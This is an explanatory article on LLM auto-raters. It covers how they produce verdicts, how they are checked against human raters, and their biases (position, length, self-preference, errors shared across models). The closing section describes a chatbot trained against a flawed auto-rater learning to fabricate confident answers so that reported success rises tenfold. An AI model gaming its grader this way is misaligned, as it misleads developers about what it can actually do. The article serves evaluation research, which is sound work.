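# Auto-raters as the baseline for judging AI outputs, and when human raters with AI assistance do better

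## What is an auto-rater, and how does it grade an output?

An auto-rater is an AI model that grades the outputs of AI models. Today it is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Many researchers call it an "LLM judge", "LLM-as-a-judge" or "autograder". People did this job first, reading a chatbot's answer and deciding whether it was correct, helpful or safe.

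Auto-raters are cheap and quick, so they have become the usual baseline for judging AI outputs, meaning the method that any other method has to beat. One alternative is to use human raters who get help from an AI assistant. Whether they do better depends a good deal on how the auto-rater grades an output and on its level of confidence.

### From answer to verdict

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model combined with one prompt (the written instruction the model receives), so changing either creates a different judge. They paired 37 models with 5 types of prompt and found that the best prompt depends heavily on the model.

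One of their eight tasks was truthfulness. It used 68 question-and-answer pairs based on TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. The answers came from Phi-4 mini, a small Microsoft model. In a hypothetical pair of this kind, the question is what happens to people who swallow watermelon seeds, and the model's answer is that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, although a large number of them can sprout in the stomach.

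A short program builds the prompt by filling in a template. The template contains the instruction (decide whether the answer is factually correct), the criteria and the required output format, and the program adds the question and the answer. In the truthfulness task, it also adds a reference, a text that states the right answer (here, that the seeds pass through the digestive system). The reference is optional, as is a search tool, which some fact-checking auto-raters use to look up a claim before they give a verdict.

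The model then writes its reasoning and its verdict. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the verdict only if it comes first. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly puts a step-by-step analysis before the score, which is a whole number from 1 to 10. In the watermelon case, the model would ideally compare the second half of the answer with the reference, find no support for the sprouting, and give the verdict "incorrect".

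Finally, the program has to find the verdict in the model's reply, which isn't always easy. Biskupski and Kleber asked for the explanation and verdict in JSON, a simple machine-readable format, and dropped every model that produced valid JSON in fewer than 90% of its replies. This eliminated seven of the 37 models, all but one of them very small. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, kept leaving out closing brackets, so the researchers adapted their program to keep it. At the next stage they had to drop three OpenAI models because content filters blocked the harmful-looking texts the models were supposed to grade. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so these particular failures are probably out of date.

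One run gives one verdict. Language models choose each next word partly at random, to a degree that a setting called temperature controls, and a second run on the same answer may end differently. For most of their tests Biskupski and Kleber set the temperature to 0, to make the verdicts as repeatable as possible. The alternative is to leave some randomness in and make use of it. Suppose the auto-rater grades the watermelon answer ten times and returns "incorrect" eight times. The majority vote, meaning the most frequent verdict, is "incorrect". The share of runs behind it, 0.8, can serve as the AI confidence, a number for how sure the auto-rater is. (Researchers also take majority votes among several human ratings of one item, and they can get an AI confidence more simply by having the model state one.)

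An auto-rater is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Running it ten times doesn't guarantee this, because a model that has absorbed the wrong belief about watermelon seeds may well return the same wrong verdict every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

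Researchers measure a rater's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with golden labels, which are the verdicts they treat as correct. These labels usually come from experts or a curated answer key, and they are only as reliable as their source. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, a single annotator wrote the labels for all 534 entries.

Golden labels are also expensive, so many teams have both human and auto-rater labels for a small set of outputs, and only auto-rater labels for a much larger set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement. The small set is needed because the auto-rater's mistakes can skew the measured failure rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of a chatbot's answers are faulty, and the auto-rater catches 80% of the faulty ones but also flags 10% of the good ones. In every hundred answers, it will flag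 8 faulty ones and 9 good ones, so a team that takes its verdicts at face value will report a failure rate of 17% instead of 10%.

Shen and colleagues use the golden labels to estimate both error rates and correct the total. They also sort the items into equal groups by the auto-rater's confidence, since an auto-rater is rarely equally reliable on all items. With the sorting, their method had up to roughly 30% less mean squared error than the strongest alternative they tried. So confidence gives some information about where the mistakes are, though nobody should read it as a literal probability.

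### Scores, choices, checklists and references

The verdict in the watermelon example was either "correct" or "incorrect". Developers often want a different format, depending on how they plan to use the result.

The simplest task for an auto-rater is to score one answer. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), this suits work that needs an absolute judgement, such as giving feedback to students or training a reward model (a model whose scores steer the training of another model). But unless the prompt defines the difference between a 6 and a 7, that difference depends on the model's training data and may vary from one model to another. DeShong and colleagues therefore used only yes-or-no questions and scales with few levels, hoping to bring auto-raters closer to experts.

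In a pairwise comparison, the auto-rater receives two answers and names the better one, so it needs no scoring scale. This is the standard format for collecting preferences, but the order of the answers can sway the verdict. The prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) tells the auto-rater not to let position influence its decision. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a more reliable method, which is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. It also has auto-raters rank whole lists of answers, then converts scores and ranks into pairwise preferences so that all the formats can be evaluated on the same test.

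With a rubric checklist, the auto-rater gives a separate yes or no on each of several criteria. For the watermelon answer, the criteria might be whether it says the seeds are harmless and whether it avoids false claims about digestion. The answer would pass one and fail the other, which is more useful to a developer than a score of 5 out of 10. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) names the ability to set different criteria for each question as the key advantage. Someone has to write those criteria, so the format is mainly worthwhile for long answers to open questions. "Rubric" can also mean a list of described score options, as it does in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which found that the order of the options affects which one the model picks.

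Comparison with a reference helps most on factual questions where the auto-rater may lack the knowledge, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains. The reference can be long. In *SurveyEval*, Zhao et al. (2025) had the auto-rater compare AI-written survey articles (overviews of a research field) with a complete human-written survey on the same topic. For the articles' outlines, they supplied written principles instead of a reference, which they judged fairer, presumably because a topic allows more than one good outline. Some tasks have no suitable reference, so *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* has no reference-based results for one of its datasets.

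Some auto-raters combine these formats. *RealMath-Eval* uses a score, a rubric and a reference answer to grade students' math solutions, with partial credit for incomplete ones. *PReMISE* gives the auto-rater two answers and a numbered list of rubrics and asks it to choose one answer overall.

### What developers use auto-raters for

The oldest use of auto-raters is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. A few lines of code can check an answer that is a number, but free text needs a rater. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists recent benchmarks that use rubric verdicts, including one by Starace and colleagues (2025) on replicating research and one by Arora and colleagues (2025) on medical chat. Smaller teams also use auto-raters to compare models for their own purposes. DeShong and colleagues had five auto-raters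 score two small models on seven metrics to find out which would better coach dental hygiene students. One model led in 29 of the 35 combinations of auto-rater and metric, but its lead did not pass the team's own statistical rule on any metric, and no dental hygiene expert has yet graded the answers.

An auto-rater can also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An automatic check can provide the score for mathematics or code but not for advice or essays, and Xu and colleagues give this as the reason for the growing interest in rubrics. An answer that meets four of five equally weighted criteria could earn 0.8. Research groups led by Huang, Gunjal and Dineen all used rubric verdicts as rewards in 2025. An auto-rater's mistakes do more harm in training than on a benchmark,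 because the model will drift towards whatever the auto-rater wrongly favours.

In filtering, an auto-rater grades each training example and the developers discard the poor ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a model by the AI company Anthropic, wrote all 4,000 of DeShong and colleagues' practice scenarios. Dental hygiene teachers can rarely review that much data, so the researchers suggest using an auto-rater instead. But they tested the auto-raters on the coaches' answers, not on the scenarios, so they argue for filtering more than they demonstrate it.

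Auto-raters also monitor systems in use. For its January *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts of its own conversations, including how successful it had been. The sample was two million transcripts, half from the Claude app and half from the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. The news site The Decoder reports that the success rate on the API was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% for tasks that would take more than five hours. It adds that Anthropic cut its productivity forecasts roughly in half. Those forecasts, which cover the whole economy, therefore relied on Claude's grades of its own work.

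In September 2026 Anthropic applied the idea to its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 nodes of varying breadth. Claude investigated how the work gets done and how much of it involves AI. A separate Claude model then assigned each node a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop).

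Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude reached this level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and reached AL5 in no area. Claude also produced these ratings. If it tends to overstate the AI's share of the work, the index will too, and the obvious way to check would be to have humans rate a sample of the tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

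### Where the practice came from

Researchers long graded free text automatically with formulas such as BLEU, which measures how much the words of an output overlap with those of a reference. These formulas miss most of what people care about in an answer. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong language model as the grader. They compared the model's verdicts with human preferences from two sources, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which they presented in the same paper. MT-Bench is a set of questions with follow-ups, on subjects like writing and mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The strongest model judges agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time.

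Auto-raters spread because they are cheap, fast and repeatable. The dental hygiene project trained six versions of its coach and tested them on 200 scenarios, which produced 1,200 answers. Scoring every answer on seven metrics takes 8,400 marks. An expert would need weeks for this, and by then there may be new models to test. DeShong and colleagues note that a chosen model can go out of date within months. A team can also run the same auto-rater with the same prompt on next year's model, as long as the vendor hasn't changed the auto-rater, whereas a new group of people would bring different grading habits.

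### Human raters, and two ways to combine them with AI

"Human judgement" can come from crowd workers, trained raters or domain experts. Crowd workers sign up on an online platform, are paid by the task, and usually get about a page of instructions. Trained raters learn detailed guidelines and apply them over weeks or months. Domain experts, such as physicians or mathematicians, know the subject itself and are the scarcest and most expensive. Any claim that AI beats "humans" therefore depends on which group it was compared with. For example, an auto-rater that does better than crowd workers on medical answers may still do worse than doctors.

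People and auto-raters can also work together. An assisted human rater receives material from an AI system before giving a verdict. This material may be the auto-rater's verdict and reasoning, a list of possible errors, or passages from a web search. For example, a rater who has never thought about watermelon seeds might read two sentences from a medical site before deciding. The human makes the final decision on every item, but may simply copy the AI's judgment.

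Routing, which papers also call deferral or hybridization, uses a rule to assign each verdict to either the auto-rater or a person. For example, the auto-rater might decide whenever its confidence is at least 0.9, and a person would decide the rest. This saves a lot of human time, but it relies on the auto-rater's confidence being low when it is wrong. A team can also combine routing with assistance by helping the people who judge the hard items.

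Anthropic oversees its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) in a similar way. Raj reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. People therefore look at about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

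## How is an auto-rater checked against human judgement?

To check an auto-rater, a team usually has people and the auto-rater grade the same outputs and then compares the two sets of grades. The comparison is harder to interpret, because giving the same answer the same grade each time, agreeing with people, and being right are three different things. Many evaluations treat a good result on one as if it established the others, but an auto-rater can be perfectly consistent and agree with every human rater and still be wrong, because the people may make the same mistake.

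In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable but not valid.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) gives an example of a reliability coefficient that mostly reflects how much the answers vary in quality, rather than how accurate the auto-rater is. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, graded 210 short science answers against checklists of ten claims each, and 180 of its replies were usable. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the golden labels contained no errors. The coefficient was KR-20, which comes from exam design and measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was a mediocre 0.5223 for the auto-rater's verdicts, but only 0.5231 for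 the golden labels, so a perfect grader would have scored about the same. In simulations that held the auto-rater's error rate at its measured 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

Comparing the auto-rater's verdicts with the golden labels showed that its main weakness was leniency. It gave answers credit for 10.4% of the claims they were missing, but overlooked only 0.1% of the claims they contained. The verdicts alone could not have shown this, and repeating the same prompt wouldn't have helped much, since that only measures the randomness in the model's choice of words. Zhu recommends rephrasing the instruction and grading the answers again to learn how much the verdicts depend on its wording.

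### Percent agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. The figure of more than 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 is a percent agreement. The measure is easy to understand, but it misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's outputs are acceptable. An auto-rater that says "acceptable" every time agrees with a perfect human rater on 90% of them but never catches a bad one.

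Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if they kept their own proportions of each verdict but assigned them at random. In the example, the auto-rater rates outputs "acceptable" 100% of the time and the human does so 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of raters and can treat the gap between a 4 and a 5 as less serious than the gap between a 1 and a 5.

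Some auto-raters do well even after this correction. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected fire-safety questions that members of the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Language models answered the questions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the agency's official reply. Two of the researchers also rated GPT-4o's own answers by hand, with the official reply and the relevant law in front of them. The results, in percent of answers, were:

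| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Auto-rater: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 |

The auto-rater agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers. It accepted 62.1% of them and people accepted 72.0%, so they would agree about 55% of the time by chance (0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280), which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The two researchers had a kappa of 0.88 with each other. The auto-rater came fairly close to a second person, though it had an official answer to compare with, which made the task much easier.

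The table also shows that the auto-rater disagreed with people mostly by rejecting answers they accepted, a pattern that neither percentage agreement nor kappa captures. People accepted nearly every answer the auto-rater accepted, but they disagreed with more than a quarter of its rejections. A developer who trusted the auto-rater would report that GPT-4o got 62% of its answers right instead of 72%.

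For scores on a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the items. Spearman's coefficient (rho) replaces each rater's scores with ranks and measures how closely the ranks match. Kendall's coefficient (tau) is the share of item pairs that the raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of the pairs. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation (r) uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line.

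These correlations stay the same if a rater scores everything one point too low. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), four auto-raters and a panel of human reviewers scored 70 one-page research proposals by student teams on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest Spearman correlation with the panel, 0.46, although its scores were on average 0.83 points too low.

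GPT-4.1, by contrast, typically scored proposals 0.48 points away from the panel's average, closer than a single human reviewer at 0.57. But it was worse at ordering them, with a Spearman correlation of 0.42 against the reviewer's 0.58. An auto-rater can stay close to the average by giving nearly everything a middling score. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, was only 0.58 points off, yet its rankings of proposals on the same research question were almost unrelated to the panel's (a tau of 0.02). The ordering therefore matters when a team wants to pick the best of several answers, and the size and direction of the errors matter when it has a fixed pass mark.

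### Which human verdict should be the standard?

The cheapest standard to check an auto-rater against is one person's verdict, but that person will make mistakes. Suppose every human rater is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no items, an auto-rater is right on 95%, and they all make their mistakes independently. The auto-rater will agree with any one person on only 77% of the items, and two people will agree with each other on 68%. Even a perfect auto-rater would agree with one person on only 80%, so low agreement may be due to mistakes in the human verdicts.

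A majority vote is better: under the same assumptions, the majority of three people is right about 90% of the time. But voting only removes mistakes that people make independently. If at least two of the three raters believe the same confident-sounding false claim, the majority is wrong too.

An expert may spot a false claim, though a single expert's rating is still one person's opinion. Where an answer key exists, a golden label taken from it avoids much of this problem, but the key often covers only part of the task. If a model forecasts how a court will rule, anyone can check the forecast against the ruling, but there is no answer key for the quality of the model's legal reasoning.

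A team that compares a reviewer with a panel's average should also leave that reviewer's own score out of the average. Chen and colleagues compared individual reviewers with an average that included their own scores but not GPT-4.1's. This inflates the reviewers' agreement with the average, so GPT-4.1 was probably not as far behind them in ordering the proposals as the figures suggest.

### The replacement test

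In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon and colleagues propose a test for whether an auto-rater could replace a human rater. To pass, the auto-rater has to match the other raters about as well as a randomly drawn member of the group does.

Suppose four people have rated the same 100 items. The researchers set aside one of them, Anna, and check for each item whether her rating or the auto-rater's is closer to the other three people's ratings. A tie counts for both. Say the auto-rater is at least as close as Anna on 88 items, and Anna is at least as close as the auto-rater on 90. The auto-rater is slightly behind, but the test allows it a margin because it costs less than a person. If the margin is 15 percentage points, the auto-rater wins against Anna when a significance test shows that it trails her by less than that. The researchers repeat this for each of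 the other three people. The auto-rater's winning rate is the share of people it wins against, and it passes the test if that rate is at least 0.5.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets and found that models can sometimes replace human raters. The strongest model they name is GPT-4o, so those results are old. Their test assumes that the same people rate every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the auto-rater's, and checks whether the mixed ratings agree with each other about as well as the all-human ratings do. About 100 items are often enough. Auto-raters passed in about half of the real-world setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

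In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the original test to German law exams. They took 15 cases with three solutions each, one by a person, one by a person working with AI and one by a model. Three blind reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution, as did the author of the case. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the same solutions with the same 100-point scheme.

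The auto-rater did well by the ordinary statistics. Its scores correlated with the blind reviewers' average at 0.76, and its pass-or-fail decisions had a kappa of 0.60. Its score typically differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, but the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points.

On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini also passed the replacement test against the blind reviewers, with a winning rate of 0.60, meaning it beat three of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 got the same result, and the other four auto-raters failed. Nagl and colleagues then repeated the test with the case author's mark as the standard. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on human-written solutions, but it scored 0.00 on model-written ones. The winning rate dropped for all six auto-raters.

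This result is concerning because auto-raters are meant to grade model-written text, and a team that had tested GPT-5.4-mini only on human work would have approved it. However, the samples were very small, with 7 to 21 items per reviewer instead of the 50 to 100 that Calderon and colleagues recommend. The 95% confidence interval for the winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95, so Nagl and colleagues call the pass promising but not established.

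The auto-rater's failure on model-written solutions is also uncertain. To pass, it must be shown to be good enough, which is hard when each reviewer graded only about nine of these solutions on average. But the small sample is probably not the only reason it failed, because its correlation with the reviewers was also lower on these solutions, at 0.64.

Even a clear pass would show only that the auto-rater is about as good as one more rater like those who took part in the test. It may still be wrong wherever those raters are wrong, and careless raters are easier to match than careful ones.

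### When human raters disagree

Qualified people can disagree widely when they grade German law exams. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks fell within a point of the answer's mean mark.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found what looks like even worse disagreement between auto-raters and humans. GPT-5.4 wrote analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three auto-raters (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then scored how thoroughly each analysis covered four legal steps, using the court's own reasoning as a reference. The students scored analyses of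 22 cases. The auto-raters agreed with one another much more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But each auto-rater's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (Spearman correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the auto-raters share a pattern of scoring that differs from human judgement.

The students' scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.09. Nearly all the scores were 4s and 5s, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and alpha measures only agreement beyond chance. The low alpha therefore doesn't mean they were scoring almost at random. On the simpler question of whether a step was present, they agreed 97% of the time and still had a kappa of only 0.14. When nearly every item deserves the same verdict, kappa and alpha can be low even for decent raters,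 while raw agreement can be high even for a useless one.

Raina and colleagues point this out, but it also weakens their case against the auto-raters. If the students' scores hardly differ, much of the difference between their averages is noise, which limits how well any rater can correlate with them. A standard formula from test theory gives a rough estimate of that limit. If the reliability of one student is 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and an auto-rater that knew the true quality of every analysis would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks much better against a maximum of 0.48 than against 1. The study is good evidence that agreement among auto-raters proves little, but weaker evidence that these auto-raters were bad.

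Auto-raters can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts spent more than 4,000 hours writing 413 questions based on real cases and grading six models' answers, with two experts grading each answer. The two experts' rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.34 to 0.43, depending on whether the rankings came from direct preferences, scores or checklists. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only auto-rater tested, reached 0.47 to 0.51 with individual experts.

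Arnal and colleagues call the auto-rater's high correlation an artefact of its exaggerated scores and reject the conclusion that it represents expert opinion better than a single expert does. The experts' average scores ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, while the auto-rater's ran from 2.72 to 4.54.

The exaggeration is real and would matter to anyone using a pass mark, but it can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scores evenly doesn't change that order. Perhaps the auto-rater favoured the generally stronger models even on questions where a weaker one had written the better answer. It could then have a high tau without being very good at judging individual answers. Or perhaps the experts' ratings were noisier, as in the hypothetical case above, where the auto-rater agreed with people on 77% of items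 and people agreed with each other on 68%. We can't tell which from the correlations alone.

This kind of disagreement affects conclusions about whole systems less than conclusions about single answers. In EuroExec, the ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient ones produced almost the same ranking of the six models. In the German law study, the other auto-raters' rankings of 12 systems correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 or more. The students and the auto-raters in the human rights study all ranked the same prompt first, although they disagreed on exact scores. When the differences between raters come from slips or personal strictness, they tend to cancel out over many items, and adding raters helps.

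Adding more raters won't settle a disagreement about what counts as good. Two executives may mark a business plan differently because one cares more about detail and the other about brevity, and neither has made a mistake. Nagl and colleagues therefore treat grades as a range of plausible expert opinions. An auto-rater whose marks fall inside that range is a reasonable extra opinion, but this doesn't show whether it judges better or worse than the human raters. To show that, researchers need golden labels that don't depend on the raters they are comparing, such as a documented fact or a calculation that anyone can repeat.

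## Where do auto-raters go wrong, and do stronger models cure it?

An auto-rater's biases push its verdicts in the same direction, so they don't average out over many items as random errors do, and a larger sample only makes the wrong result look more certain. Stronger models show less of some biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position in the prompt. There is much less evidence that stronger models avoid the mistakes that models share, which are also the hardest to find.

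### Order and length

An auto-rater receives both answers as one stretch of text, so it can favor an answer because of where it appears. Researchers measure this position bias by swapping the order of the answers and counting how often the verdict changes. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models gave contradictory verdicts on 25% to 76% of 1,120 answer pairs when the order was swapped.

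A verdict can also change by chance, especially if the two answers are about equally good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore measured how strongly each of 21 models leaned towards one position overall. They showed every MT-Bench pair in both orders, so an unbiased auto-rater would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model, was 19 points off. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable model, giving nearly identical verdicts when they reran a prompt. The newest models generally leaned less than the small ones, but GPT-5.4 was still 8 points off.

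The bias also depends on the material, so testing a model on one benchmark may not reveal how biased it is on another. It is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in only one.

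Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. A likely cause is that longer answers are often more complete, so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01 at most) between the verdict and the difference in length in any of the 21 models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) instead added harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky pairs, and checked whether this affected the verdict. By their measure, the bias was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 13% for MiniMax's much stronger models.

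The filler test is better evidence because it changes only the length. In ordinary answers, length and quality often go together, so a sound auto-rater could show a correlation between length and score, and the lack of one is hard to interpret. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt format, and they warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

### A preference for its own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including answers they had written themselves. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Even the models that wrote some of the weakest answers did this.

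One explanation for why auto-raters favour their own writing is that they favour familiar text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that auto-raters favour low-perplexity text, whoever wrote it.

But familiarity probably explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* compared auto-raters' verdicts on their own and other models' outputs when both had similarly low perplexity. Its measure of self-preference, a ratio that would be 1 if there were none, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. On the coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the auto-raters recognised as their own.

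An auto-rater may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. To get around this, Chae, Kim and colleagues had models score selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the source (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). Self-preference then disappeared. Labelling a selection as the model's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Self-preference may therefore need some cue about the source. Style can supply that cue in written answers, so hiding the models' names probably isn't enough to prevent it.

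Choosing a different model from the same developer may not be enough either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Nine of the twelve pairings between different models built on Alibaba's Qwen showed a preference within the family.

### Questions the auto-rater can't answer itself

An auto-rater can judge the tone of a letter without being able to write a good one, but it is much harder for it to check a solution to a difficult mathematics problem that it can't solve. Without a reference answer, it has to work out the answer itself, and if it gets that wrong, it may accept a wrong solution or reject a right one. The cleanest test of this would be to grade the same solutions with and without a reference answer.

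JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 items labelled for objective correctness, many from mathematics and coding, gives a rougher indication. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the labels 67% of the time, GPT-5.4 81% and Claude Opus 4.6 96%. Guessing would give about 50%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same three models all scored between 83% and 85%. So stronger models are far better at recognising a correct solution, but the improvement hardly shows on a benchmark of preferences. GPT-5.4 might have scored higher if the researchers had not switched off its built-in reasoning.

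But developers also want to grade the strongest models, and the auto-rater may be no more capable than the model it grades. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, in this case, no method of correcting the auto-rater's verdicts can reduce the number of golden labels a team needs by more than half.

### Errors that models share

If a chatbot and its auto-rater have both learned the same myth about watermelon seeds, the auto-rater will mark the chatbot's wrong answer as correct, and only a golden label from an independent source can reveal the mistake.

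An auto-rater from another company might not have learned the myth, but it could have. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some benchmarks, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of several auto-raters can do, since a majority vote only removes independent mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The golden label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

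effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of auto-raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine auto-raters give nine effective votes if r is 0 and one if r is 1. The measured r was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine auto-raters was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent auto-raters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

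This result may partly reflect ambiguity in many of the sentence pairs, where the models could share a reasonable reading that most of the 100 people didn't. But Kohli got a similar result on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with fixed labels. The nine votes amounted to 1.99 effective votes, and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, against 95.5% for its best member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure on RewardBench, 3.51 effective votes from ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

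Using models from different companies doesn't prevent them from making similar errors. The two models in Kohli's panel with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asking all nine models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth roughly twice as many effective votes as panels of models. Repeated votes from a single model are usually worth even less than votes from different models. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLMBar, the errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97.

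### Training against an auto-rater

A model trained against an auto-rater learns whatever the auto-rater rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions it can't answer. At first it admits this 90 times and makes up a confident answer 10 times. The auto-rater rejects every admission but accepts 30% of the made-up answers, so it reports 3 successes. If training leads the chatbot to make up an answer every time, the auto-rater will report 30 successes. To the developer, this looks like a tenfold improvement, although the chatbot still can't answer any of the questions.

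The chatbot doesn't have to intend this, though people can also deliberately write text that exploits an auto-rater's weaknesses. Grading the trained chatbot with the same auto-rater won't reveal the problem, and an auto-rater from another company may accept many of the same inventions because the two auto-raters' errors overlap so much. The developer needs golden labels that weren't used in training, and new ones as training continues, because the chatbot's typical mistakes will change.

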